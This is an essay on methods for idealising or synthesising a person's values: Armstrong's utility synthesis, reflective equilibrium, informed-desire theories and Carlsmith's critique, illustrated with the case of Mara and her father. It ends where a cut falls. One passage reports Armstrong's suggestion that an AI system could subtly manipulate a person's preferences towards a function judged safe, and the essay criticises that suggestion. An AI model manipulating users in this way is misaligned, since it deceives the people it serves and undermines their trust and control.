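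All this assumes that Mara can compare the strength of her duty with the strength of her wish for security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some values may be incommensurable, with no common scale for comparing them. If that is true of Mara's reasons, the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 don't describe anything she thinks, and the sum avoids Arrow's theorem only by relying on made-up comparisons of strength.

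### Choosing the scale

Even if Mara's reasons are comparable, the weights mean nothing until we know the range of the scores. A simple rule is to give the worst available plan 0 on each reason and the best one 1. Her scores for duty already fit this rule. The lowest scores for security and growth are 0.2 and 0.1, so we have to rescale both sets to run from 0 to 1. The totals become F 0.575, J 0.517 and S 0.2, and caring for her father still has the highest total.

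But Armstrong's method extends each preference to all possible situations, so the ends of the scale could just as well be the best and worst situations imaginable. Mara could do much worse by her father than study abroad. For example, she could take his savings and leave him when he was ill. Suppose this is the new 0 for duty, and it is as far below studying abroad as studying abroad is below caring for him. The duty scores become F 1, J 0.65 and S 0.5. If the other scores stay as they were in the first table, the totals are F 0.64, J 0.705 and S 0.51, so keeping her job now has the highest total.

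Mara hasn't changed her mind. Stretching the scale for duty has halved the differences between her three plans, which affects the ranking in the same way as halving the weight of duty. The ranking depends only on the weight multiplied by the size of the scale, so it makes no sense to ask her for weights before settling the scale.

Armstrong mentions that we could normalise using either a principled rule chosen in advance or the trade-offs already in a person's mental models. The second seems much better. Mara may have no idea what share of her concern goes to duty, but she can probably say how much income she would give up to be with her father every day instead of at weekends. Answers like that determine both the weight and the scale.

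Armstrong accepts that parts of the method will remain arbitrary. He doubts that an optimal result exists and aims for an adequate one, meaning that it isn't disastrous by the person's current values and that her strong preferences strongly influence it. Different choices along the way may lead to different results, and he hopes all of them will be acceptable. He also expects some protection from including everything a person wants, since a strong preference against killing everyone will count against any combination of other preferences that would lead to that outcome. This is reasonably reassuring for Mara, who could live with either F or J. But when the method ranks one above the other, she has little reason to think she has learned something about herself.

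### Objections and replies

The computer scientist Wei Dai worried that using Armstrong's method means taking a side in moral philosophy. If there is a true moral theory, for example that we should maximise total pleasure, then a procedure that blends everyone's existing preferences would shape only a small part of the future according to that theory. By the theory's own standard, that would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong replied that he isn't opposed to moral realism in principle, and would defer to a moral theory if somebody gave compelling reasons for it. But he thinks this very unlikely, and wants realists to define their terms and start proving their claims. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Wei Dai, who was uncertain whether realism is true and didn't want to commit the future to one side while the question was open.

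Wei Dai also objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. He would worry less about applying the method to a careful moral philosopher such as William MacAskill than to most people. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would shift weight from the meta-preferences to the preferences. This reply is weak, because somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and the person who holds them presumably doesn't think they are. The designer would then be using their own values to decide something that the method supposedly leaves to the person.

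Even MacAskill is a difficult case. Wei Dai pointed out that MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, so a system that extracted his meta-preferences correctly would have to learn to do philosophy too, and nobody knows how to teach it. Armstrong expected a more modest result, in which MacAskill would roughly understand why his utility function came out as it did, but would find parts of it ad hoc and the whole less coherent than he would like.

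These objections reflect a concern about timing. Wei Dai thinks there is a small hope that people will one day agree on how to do philosophy well, as they now largely agree on how to do mathematics and science. Armstrong's method would lock in people's values before that happens. Armstrong thinks values will soon stop changing in any case, once people can modify themselves. So they disagree largely about whether waiting is possible. Wei Dai said that schemes like this would be unnecessary without a race to build advanced AI.

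#### The person who says no

In 2018 Armstrong used the phrase "You're not the boss of me!" for people's tendency to reject any utility function handed to them. He suggested that if a person would object equally to every result, the method may as well ignore the objection, because it gives no reason to choose one result over another. If she would object more to some results than to others, the method can try to reduce her objections and weigh that against her other preferences. He also liked the idea of involving her in building the function, so that she would feel it was partly hers.

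Armstrong went further and suggested that, if we are confident that the function is fairly safe, we might want the AI system to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't let the person change the function, since she might learn from the consequences, and would trust the system less if she caught it manipulating her. The reader was right, because Armstrong takes great care to keep manipulation out of the questions that produce a person's preferences, and it would be strange to then allow it in order to protect the resulting function.

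#### Growth, purity and cruelty

Some people want their values to keep developing. Armstrong can accommodate part of this, because people often treat learning facts as moral learning. For example, someone might want to become an anarchist if anarchism turns out to make people flourish, and a fixed utility function can include that condition. He could also programme a person to become gradually less selfish, but this feels to him like a cheat, since she would already know how her values would end up. Real openness to change is harder to keep, because an agent that pursues its goals efficiently will tend to get rid of it, and Armstrong leaves this problem unsolved.

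Averaging over what a person might come to value raises a related difficulty. Suppose Mara is equally likely to end up caring intensely about studying or not caring about it at all. The 2018 version of the method would give studying half weight, which would be wrong whichever way she develops.

Blending cannot satisfy a preference for purity. Armstrong noticed that some utilitarians strongly prefer a theory that is 100% utilitarian to one that is 99.99% utilitarian and 0.01% something else. A weighted sum will almost always include that small remainder, so it does not satisfy them.

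Armstrong openly accepts that his method gives a cruel person a cruel utility function. The method removes preferences that depend on factual mistakes, so if someone is harsh towards strangers only because he wrongly believes they are dangerous, it would remove that harshness. If he would be just as harsh knowing the truth, the harshness stays. Armstrong would deal with it later, by removing preferences for harming others before combining different people's utility functions. This fits his aim of describing what one person wants, but it would not protect a cruel man's family from a system that serves only him.

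### The method since 2019

Armstrong put the chance that his approach would lead to safe AI at a little over 10%, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches at 95%. He saw many gaps in the details but no large conceptual ones. He warned, however, that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956, hoping to make major progress on artificial intelligence in one summer, could have said the same about their plan.

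Six weeks later, *Toy model piece #1* (2019) changed Armstrong's definition of a partial preference, because the old one couldn't represent a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". The robot example followed in October and appears to be the fullest worked version of the method. When someone later asked for open problems, Armstrong suggested making the ideas in that example work better and more generally. His subsequent work on concept extrapolation develops only one part of the method, extending preferences to new situations.

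Other researchers have found practical uses for the weighted sum central to Armstrong's method. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a person's preferences as a weighted combination of features that are the same for everyone. Their system learns these features first and can then adapt quickly to a particular person. In Mara's case, duty, security and growth would be the shared features, and only the weights would be her own.

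## How reflective equilibrium works

Reflective equilibrium starts from what Mara thinks is right, whereas Armstrong's method starts from what she wants. Mara herself compares her moral judgements with general principles, and where they conflict she changes whichever she finds less credible.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that we justify rules of inference by testing them against the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by testing them against the rules we accept. Rawls later brought the method into ethics and named it.

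Rawls starts only from considered judgements, and he also leaves out any that the person makes hesitantly. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks it is a mistake to leave out hesitant judgements. Suppose one principle agrees with ten judgements that Mara holds tentatively, while a rival agrees with one that she is sure of and with nothing else she believes. Excluding the tentative judgements would favour the rival before Mara had weighed the one judgement against the ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the method describes a more worrying case, in which someone with far-right commitments is also faintly drawn to equality. Leaving out his hesitant judgements would remove the ones most likely to change his mind.

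### Two rounds of revision

Suppose Mara starts with three considered judgements:

- It would be wrong to leave her father without help.
- It would be wrong to leave his care to a paid carer.
- Her friend Tom, whose father abandoned him as a baby, does nothing wrong by refusing to look after him now.

She looks for a principle that would explain them, and tries "Grown children must look after their parents when the parents can no longer cope." This fits her judgements about her own father, but it implies that Tom is doing wrong. She is much surer that Tom is doing nothing wrong than she is of a principle she has only just thought of, so she changes the principle to "Grown children must repay their parents for bringing them up." This fits her judgement about Tom, because he has nothing to repay.

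In the second round she tests the new principle against her judgement about carers. When she was small, her father went out to work and paid a childminder, and she thinks he brought her up well. If he could look after her by paying someone, it is hard to see why she can't repay him the same way. She could save her judgement by requiring repayment in person, but that seems to ask more of her than she thinks her father owed her. She also remembers that she began to disapprove of carers after a remark by her aunt. This time she gives up the judgement and keeps the principle.

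Her principle and her remaining judgements now agree. They don't determine which plan she should choose, because all three are permissible as long as somebody looks after her father properly. Her original cycle of preferences could remain after this process, because it was about what she would rather do, not what it would be wrong to do.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

So far Mara has considered only her own judgements and the principles that occurred to her. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, distinguishes narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. A person reaches a narrow equilibrium when she finds principles that match her initial judgements, with only minor corrections to them. To reach a wide one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. Both Rawls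 and Daniels favoured the wide version.

This might lead Mara to reject her principle. Debts usually come from agreements, and no child agrees to be brought up. The principle also implies that a woman whose loving father was too ill to look after her would owe him nothing. If Mara finds that hard to believe, she might decide that what children owe their parents depends on their relationship rather than on past services. Her narrow equilibrium was stable only because she hadn't yet thought of these objections.

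A wider theory supports a principle only if it has some support of its own. If Mara defends her new principle with a theory of the family that she accepts only because it explains her judgements about her father, she counts those judgements twice. Daniels therefore requires that wider theories rest at least partly on other judgements. Some critics think this rule is unnecessary, because anyone who invents a theory to suit her judgements isn't following the method honestly. But people can do this without noticing, so the rule seems useful.

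Rawls's ideal was to consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, which nobody can do. In practice he compared his own theory of justice with a few familiar rivals.

Philosophers also disagree about how far reflection may take a person from her initial judgements. Catherine Elgin holds that a person should keep these judgements unless she has a reason to drop them. Michael DePaul gives them no such priority, and allows for something like a conversion, in which reading Marx or Nietzsche overturns a person's whole outlook. Knight agrees with DePaul and thinks people should also seek out experiences that correct for a limited background. For instance, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. On this radical version, a person's initial judgements may be of little use in predicting her final ones.

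### A formal model

Critics often complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. In response, Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a computer model of narrow reflective equilibrium in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021).

The model contains a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a record of which ones imply which. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them. If C₀ stands for her initial commitments, her overall score is

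Z = a × A(C, T) + s × S(T) + f × F(C, C₀),

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The three measures are:

- *Account*, A, is how well the theory fits her current commitments. It has a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. We divide the total by the number of sentences, square the result and subtract it from 1.
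- *Systematicity*, S, is how much follows from how few principles. We divide the number of principles minus one by the number of sentences in the theory's content, square the result and subtract it from 1. Any theory with a single principle therefore scores 1.
- *Faithfulness*, F, is how much of her starting point survives. It has a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed, which we convert into a score in the same way as for account. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

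The computer holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest Z. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Z can't fall at any step, and Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

#### Mara in the model

Their main example has seven sentences, identified only by number, which we can fill in with Mara's concerns. Two of them are rival principles. The *help principle* is that anyone in need must get help, but it doesn't matter who gives it. The *repayment principle* is now stricter than the one Mara reached earlier, and requires children to repay their parents in person. The other five are judgements, on which the principles have these implications:

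| Judgement | Help principle | Repayment principle |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour in the same need must get help | True | No view |
| A good carer would do as well as Mara | True | False |
| It would be wrong to leave her father without help | True | True |
| It would be wrong to study abroad even with a good carer in place | False | True |
| Mara owes her father thanks for bringing her up | No view | True |

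The two principles contradict each other about the carer. Suppose Mara starts by accepting the repayment principle and the first three judgements. These also conflict about the carer, so her starting position is inconsistent. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

She first chooses a theory. The help principle contradicts one of her commitments, the repayment principle, and has two consequences on which she had no view. Its total penalty is 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so Z is 0.982. If she kept the repayment principle as her theory, Z would be 0.940, because that principle contradicts her judgement about carers and doesn't imply her judgement about the neighbour. She therefore adopts the help principle.

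She then adjusts her commitments by dropping the repayment principle and accepting everything that follows from the help principle, including that she may study abroad if a good carer is in place. This raises Z to 0.998, and no further change would improve it.

#### What faithfulness adds

Mara could also have built a perfectly coherent position around the repayment principle by giving up her judgements about the neighbour and the carer. Account and systematicity would both be 1, as they are in the position she reached. The help principle scores higher, 0.998 to 0.992, only because it requires her to give up one initial commitment instead of two.

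Without the faithfulness term, the two positions would tie with a third, in which she thinks it is fine to leave her father without help and rejects both of the principles that forbid it. Even with the term, this third position scores 0.967, because faithfulness has a weight of only 0.1. The step-by-step process still wouldn't lead her to it, because the process begins by looking for a theory that fits her actual commitments. Her starting point therefore affects the result through both the score and the steps she takes.

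Giving faithfulness more weight makes the method more conservative, and too much weight would be self-defeating. If faithfulness counted for more than account, Mara would go on accepting the repayment principle even after adopting a theory that contradicts it. Nobody has established what the weights should be. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that they might be part of the method, depend on the topic, or be up to the person. They also point out that critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are making a claim about weights that its defenders never specified.

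Another of their cases shows how the model can discard a harmless judgement. Suppose Mara starts with all five judgements in the table and neither principle. The two principles fit equally well, so the model picks one at random, and the same starting point can lead to two different equilibria. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, she first adopts the repayment principle and keeps "A neighbour in the same need must get help" as a second principle. Dropping the second principle raises systematicity by as much as it lowers account, and systematicity has more weight, so she drops it. At the next step she stops accepting it as a judgement too. Nothing she believed contradicted it, and she gave it up only because it didn't follow from her one remaining principle.

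This result depends on giving systematicity a large weight and treating every commitment as equally strong. A real person who felt strongly about her neighbour would presumably keep two principles. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks weights for individual commitments, and say these weights would be easy to add.

They also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs, it ended at a state with the highest possible Z for that starting point. In 75% of those successful runs, the theory also implied all of the final commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random in their four main cases, the two figures were 88% and 65%. The process can miss the best state because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, and sometimes an improvement requires changing both at once.

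The simulations show that the method can be stated precisely and usually reaches its target. Because the weights and measures define what counts as an improvement, the results don't show that the target is worth reaching. They also concern only one person at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports that it was surprisingly difficult to get a community of simulated people to agree.

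### The objection from poor inputs

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs more coherent doesn't justify them unless some of them were credible to begin with. In a passage that Knight quotes, Brandt asks, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Peter Singer was similarly suspicious of many moral judgements because he thought they derive from abandoned religions, warped attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive.

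The formal model illustrates Brandt's point. Someone who starts out believing it is fine to leave a parent without help, and who rejects both principles, gets a perfect score of 1 without changing anything. Faithfulness favours staying close to one's starting beliefs just as strongly when they are bad as when they are decent, like Mara's.

Singer later developed the objection using the psychology of moral judgement. Many people think it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Using brain scans, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer argues that evolution gave us a strong emotional reaction to pushing someone but not to diverting a trolley, because our ancestors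 faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until recently.

On this view, an intuition works like a rule of thumb. It may serve people well in the circumstances that shaped it and still fail in unusual ones. This is a problem for philosophers, who often test principles on bizarre cases, where such rules would be least reliable. It is less of a problem for Mara's judgements about her father, since people have long looked after ageing parents.

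#### How defenders reply

One reply is that Brandt considers only the initial judgements and ignores how people then examine and revise them. Mara, for example, gave up her judgement about carers once she saw that it conflicted with her view of her own upbringing. T. M. Scanlon argues that the justification comes from this process of examining judgements and perhaps changing them. This reply is stronger for wide equilibrium than for narrow equilibrium, in which few judgements change.

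Knight answers Brandt more directly. He argues that when someone believes a moral claim after removing obvious distortions, her belief is weak evidence for the claim, which stronger evidence could override. But no observation can show us what is right or wrong, so weak evidence may be all anybody has. This is a fair reply to the charge that considered judgements are no better than fiction. It doesn't help much when two people have reflected equally carefully and hold opposite beliefs, because each belief is then evidence for its own claim.

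Wide equilibrium can also accommodate Singer's argument. If Mara finds it convincing, she can exclude judgements that come from outdated emotional reactions, or include them at first and revise them later. Singer complains that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to empty, and Joseph Raz thought that it returns us to ordinary philosophical argument. Scanlon accepts much of this but denies that the method is empty, because it rules out both declaring any group of judgements justified before reflection begins and excluding any group in advance.

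Singer's own argument supports Scanlon. The evolutionary story explains why people react differently to the two trolley cases. To conclude that they should ignore the difference, Singer also needs the claim that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone is ancient or recent. That claim is a considered judgement, and he uses it to revise other judgements, so he seems to be using reflective equilibrium to argue against it.

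The hardest case for defenders of reflective equilibrium is somebody who remains firmly convinced, after full reflection, that killing at random is a duty. One defence, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, compares him to a scientist who follows the usual procedures but is so determined to deny climate change that the findings are still unreasonable. The comparison is reasonable, but defenders who use it concede part of Brandt's point, because it implies that reaching equilibrium isn't enough to justify a view. The method also relies on reflection to correct bias, but there is some evidence that reflection doesn't stop even professional philosophers from being swayed by the order in which they read cases.

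### Armstrong's sense of the term

Armstrong's equilibrium, in which preferences and meta-preferences agree, differs from Rawls's. Mara could reach Rawls's equilibrium by deciding that hiring a carer is permissible, yet still feel ruled by guilt and wish she weren't. Her moral views would be settled, but her preferences and meta-preferences would still conflict.

The rules for resolving the conflict also differ. Mara could satisfy Armstrong's description either by becoming less ruled by guilt or by no longer minding it, because it doesn't specify which should change. With Rawls's method, she may give up a judgement only if she comes to think it is mistaken, not just because it is inconvenient.

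This difference matters for Armstrong's objection that equilibrium is too easy to reach. Someone with no preferences, or only very simple ones, has few or none that could conflict. If Mara stopped caring about her father and her studies, and wanted to care only about her job, she would be in equilibrium in his sense. But under Rawls's method, she would first need to be convinced that her judgements about her father were wrong. A milder version of the objection still applies to Rawls's method, because a strong preference for simple principles can make someone drop a harmless judgement, as Mara did with her neighbour. Knight hopes to avoid this by letting people build hybrid theories from the parts of existing theories they find convincing.

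Armstrong also objects that a moral outlook judged only by its own standards could drift arbitrarily far from where it began. This objection applies fully to the radical version of Rawls's method, less to Elgin's, and hardly at all to narrow equilibrium. Whether drift is a fault depends on whether moral judgements can be mistaken. If they can, a person who ends up far from where she started may have learned something. Armstrong doubts that there are moral facts to learn, so he has more reason to see drift as a loss.

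In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says he wants a result that is self-consistent and also "not too far from where it started". The second condition serves the same purpose as faithfulness, which his description of reflective equilibrium leaves out. He is therefore comparing his own proposal, which is tied to the starting point, with a version of reflective equilibrium that is not. One could add a faithfulness term to that version, which would keep more of the original preferences but reduce agreement between preferences and meta-preferences. The dispute would then be about the term's weight, and Armstrong would presumably want far more than 0.1.

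Brandt's objection only partly applies to preferences. A preference for studying abroad doesn't claim that anything is true, so calling it a fiction makes little sense. But the worry about where judgements come from also applies to preferences. If the people in Armstrong's example who were bred to be slaves want to be slaves and want to keep wanting it, their preferences and meta-preferences agree perfectly, and the breeders are responsible for both.

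## Preferences a better-informed self would have

If the people in Armstrong's example learned that breeders had made them want to be slaves, some might stop wanting it. Theories of idealised preferences are based on what these people would want once they knew, rather than what they want now.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two everyday reasons for idealising preferences. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would be bad for her. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it and doesn't know he would love it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a moral reason. If a person's disapproval were enough to make something wrong for her, her moral views could never be mistaken, and she would gain nothing by thinking about them.

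### From informed desires to extrapolated volition

Richard Brandt, who objected that reflective equilibrium relies on poor inputs, proposed in 1979 that a person should confront her desires with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, at moments when the facts could affect her. On his account, a desire is rational if it survives this process or if the process would produce it.

Suppose Mara doesn't know that her employer would hold her job open for the year her course lasts, or that the university would let her start a year late. She prefers her job (J) to studying abroad (S) only because she thinks she would lose the job if she left. She prefers studying abroad to caring for her father (F) only because she thinks this is her last chance to study. Her preference for F over J doesn't depend on either belief.

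| What Mara learns | J or S? | S or F? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | J | S | None, because of the cycle |
| Her employer would hold her job | S | S | S, F, J |
| The university would hold her place | J | F | F, J, S |
| Both facts | S | F | F, S, J |

Learning either fact would remove the cycle. But if she learned only about her job, she would go abroad, whereas if she learned both facts, she would look after her father. Learning a true fact can therefore lead a person away from what she would want if she knew everything, which is a good reason to require all the relevant information, as Brandt did.

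The cycle disappears here only because two of her answers rested on mistakes. If it came from a conflict between things she cares about, her preferences could still be cyclic even if she knew every relevant fact.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed self is an adviser. The preferences that count are those she would want the actual person to have, not those she would have for herself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

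The two versions can give different results, because full information changes a person's situation. An informed Mara already knows her father's prognosis, so she has no reason to ring the hospital about it, but she would want the actual Mara to ring. She might also know that the actual Mara loses her temper when she is tired, and want her to pay for help at weekends.

Philosophers usually treat both theories as accounts of what is good for a person. Such accounts have to leave out some of her informed preferences, since a fully informed Mara might prefer to look after her father even if she knew it would ruin her life. As Sobel notes, deciding which to leave out has proved difficult.

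Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, idealises everybody's preferences together. He wanted to give a very powerful AI system a goal that didn't depend on its programmers' moral opinions. The system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agreed.

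Yudkowsky's simplest case is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Saying that Fred wants box B hardly seems like extrapolation. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims to be protecting other people, but he actually hates Steve. He also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates no one. If Fred felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants. This correction relies on Fred's meta-preferences as well as the facts.

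Yudkowsky calls the result *distant* if it would be hard to explain to the person as he is now. A result counts for less if it is distant, or if what the person would come to want is unpredictable or contradictory. When people disagree, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused preference of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with them.

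Yudkowsky didn't think friends should override each other's choices by guessing what they would want if they knew more. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky also meant his extrapolation procedure only as a first step, to find out what procedure people would like to replace it with.

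### Nobody can live every life first

To rank her plans with full information, Mara has to know what each would be like to live through. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel quotes, wanted the person to have a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual". In 1994, Sobel argued that nobody could have such a forecast for every possible life. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. The same might be true of Mara living alone in a foreign city for the first time. If her ideal self has already done this in one life, she can't experience it as a first time in the next.

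Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, and each of Mara's plans would change her character in a different way. Years of caring for her father might make her patient and rather solitary, while years abroad might make her restless. Her ideal self must have some character, and that character will make some of these lives easier to appreciate than others.

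One possible solution is for the ideal self to live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones each time, and to recover all the memories at the end. Her memories of one life then wouldn't affect how she experienced the next. But she would still have to compare the lives while feeling the conflicting enthusiasms she had acquired from them, and her verdict might depend on which memories came back last.

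Order can affect simpler comparisons too. Sobel describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the tasters clean their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. We could imagine doing the same for Mara, whose three lives can come in six orders. If she ranked caring for her father first after all six, the order wouldn't matter. If she ranked it first after four and ranked studying abroad first after the other two, we could say that most better-informed versions of Mara would stay, but it would be misleading to say that a better-informed Mara has one preference.

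Defenders can require less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. These standards are much easier to meet, since Mara needs to picture only three plans and can talk to people who have tried something like them. But the results are less precise, and her preference for studying abroad over caring for her father was worth only 1 point, which is probably less than the error in her picture of either life. Sobel still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available, though he accepts that they face other serious objections.

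### Why the ideal self should have any authority

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raises a problem that would remain even if full information were possible. The problem applies to theories on which a person's informed preference *makes* something good for her, and wouldn't arise if the preference were only evidence of what is good for her.

Enoch compares idealising a person with cleaning a watch and changing its batteries. Servicing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a better watch is more likely to be right. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and cleaning it would be pointless. Likewise, if Mara's preferences determine what is good for her, it isn't clear why we should improve them first. Her actual preferences seem to have the best claim to settle what is good for her, but they often give absurd results, as with the doomed marriage.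 Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise to avoid these results, which would mean they already have some other idea of what is good for people. He makes one exception, for theorists who admit that ordinary thinking treats values as independent facts and who propose to revise that thinking. Sobel says Brandt and Railton both offered their theories in this spirit.

Sobel also answers Enoch directly, arguing that an ideal self has independent facts to get right, namely what each option would be like, and that these aren't facts about value. If Mara wants to study abroad because she imagines sunny afternoons in a library, but the course takes place in a windowless laboratory, she wants something that isn't on offer. Her informed desires are more truly desires for the options themselves. So someone who thinks a person's good depends on what she wants has a reason to prefer informed desires that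 doesn't assume anything about which desires are good.

He adds that full information would be a strange way to rig the answers, since critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. He also disagrees with Enoch's suggestion that such a person's preferences are alien to us. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" about a new food is appealing to the child's own tastes, even if the child doesn't want the food yet.

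Sobel's argument is a good defence of adding information, though Enoch rejected it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The argument doesn't justify other improvements, such as making Mara calmer or more generous, because they wouldn't give her a more accurate picture of the laboratory. It therefore supports much of what Brandt and Railton wanted, but not Yudkowsky's idea of making people more like the people they wish they were.

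### Carlsmith's three complaints

Joe Carlsmith used to treat a theory of this kind as roughly his best guess about ethics. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he no longer thinks it can provide an authoritative standard for what a person should value.

Carlsmith starts with eight people whose preferences seem to need correcting. Alfred, for example, wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot made by aliens. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't want this. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap her holiday tickets. Carlsmith points out that only Alfred is making a straightforward mistake about how to get what he already wants. He supposes that if Francene thought about the money she was losing, she would rank New York first,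 San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. But, as with Mara, the losses give her a reason to break the cycle without giving her a reason to break it there, since giving up a different preference would have saved her just as much.

Full information would also make a person very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This "galaxy Joe" can't explain the appeal beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness and mentioning abstract jazz. He insists that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad.

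Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes. What he should value depends on whether his ideal self has read the novel, and the facts don't determine whether he should read it.

#### Choosing the procedure

Somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. Carlsmith first considers whether one procedure could be best regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but it leaves many questions open, such as whether the ideal self should decide when calm or when emotional, and how far she should sacrifice her intuitions for a simpler theory. If there is no independent truth about value, we can't check which of these procedures is more accurate.

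The person's own attitudes could instead determine what her ideal self is like. Harriet wishes she weren't sadistic, so her ideal self wouldn't be. But both the wish and the sadism are desires of hers, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically take priority. In Armstrong's synthesis it doesn't, because meta-preferences have weights like other preferences. People are also internally conflicted about how to reflect. And if a person's current view of reflection is beyond criticism, she can't reject a procedure on the grounds that it would destroy something she loves.

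It is circular to tell a person to use the procedure her ideal self would choose, because she needs a procedure to determine who her ideal self is. It is like holding a vote on the best way to vote and insisting on using the best way to vote. The ideal self's approval of the procedure that produced her is too easy a test. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to care about paperclips. Extra checking doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten approving every step, and still wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

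The indeterminacy complaint is that different reasonable procedures may produce different ideal selves. Someone's choice of procedure could depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast, and the result could depend on the order in which he reads his books. Carlsmith considers two replies: the procedures might all lead to similar values, or it might not matter much if they don't. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald person may have. Similarly, if none of someone's plausible ideal selves wants to spend eternity eating bricks, doing so would be a mistake for him, whatever else they disagree about. Likewise, if every better-informed Mara rejected her job, but they split between her father and studying abroad, she would have good reason to drop J but no guidance on choosing between the other two.

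Carlsmith's remaining complaint is that the theory makes people passive. According to the theory, Mara should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, this means she should do whatever she would do in her present situation. She has no better-informed self left to consult and still has to choose. Carlsmith thinks people create their values through some choices rather than discovering them, and that they have to make such choices throughout the process, not only at the end.

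#### What he keeps

Carlsmith still accepts that a person can be wrong about how to get what she values, and that she can choose how far to trust an imagined self's verdict. He sometimes imagines a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how other lives go. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. But when a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

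This is a convincing account of how Mara might use her better-informed selves, since she will make the final choice herself. It is less useful to a guardian who has to decide for her while she is unconscious. He can't create Mara's values on her behalf, and an imperfect guess at what she would want if she knew more may be the best standard he has.

A reader suggested keeping idealisation as a temporary theory until philosophers work out what morality really is. Carlsmith had once thought something similar, because reflecting as well as one can seems sensible on any view of ethics. He now doubts that "reflecting as well as one can" describes a definite procedure. Another reader agreed that the theory fails as a definition of what is good but thought it a useful rule of thumb, especially if people idealise themselves in small steps and each self approves the next. Carlsmith found this reasonable,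 and it surely is for a few obvious improvements, such as getting some sleep before deciding.

### How approved steps can lead somewhere terrible

A long series of small steps is riskier. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines seven versions of himself, each designing the next.

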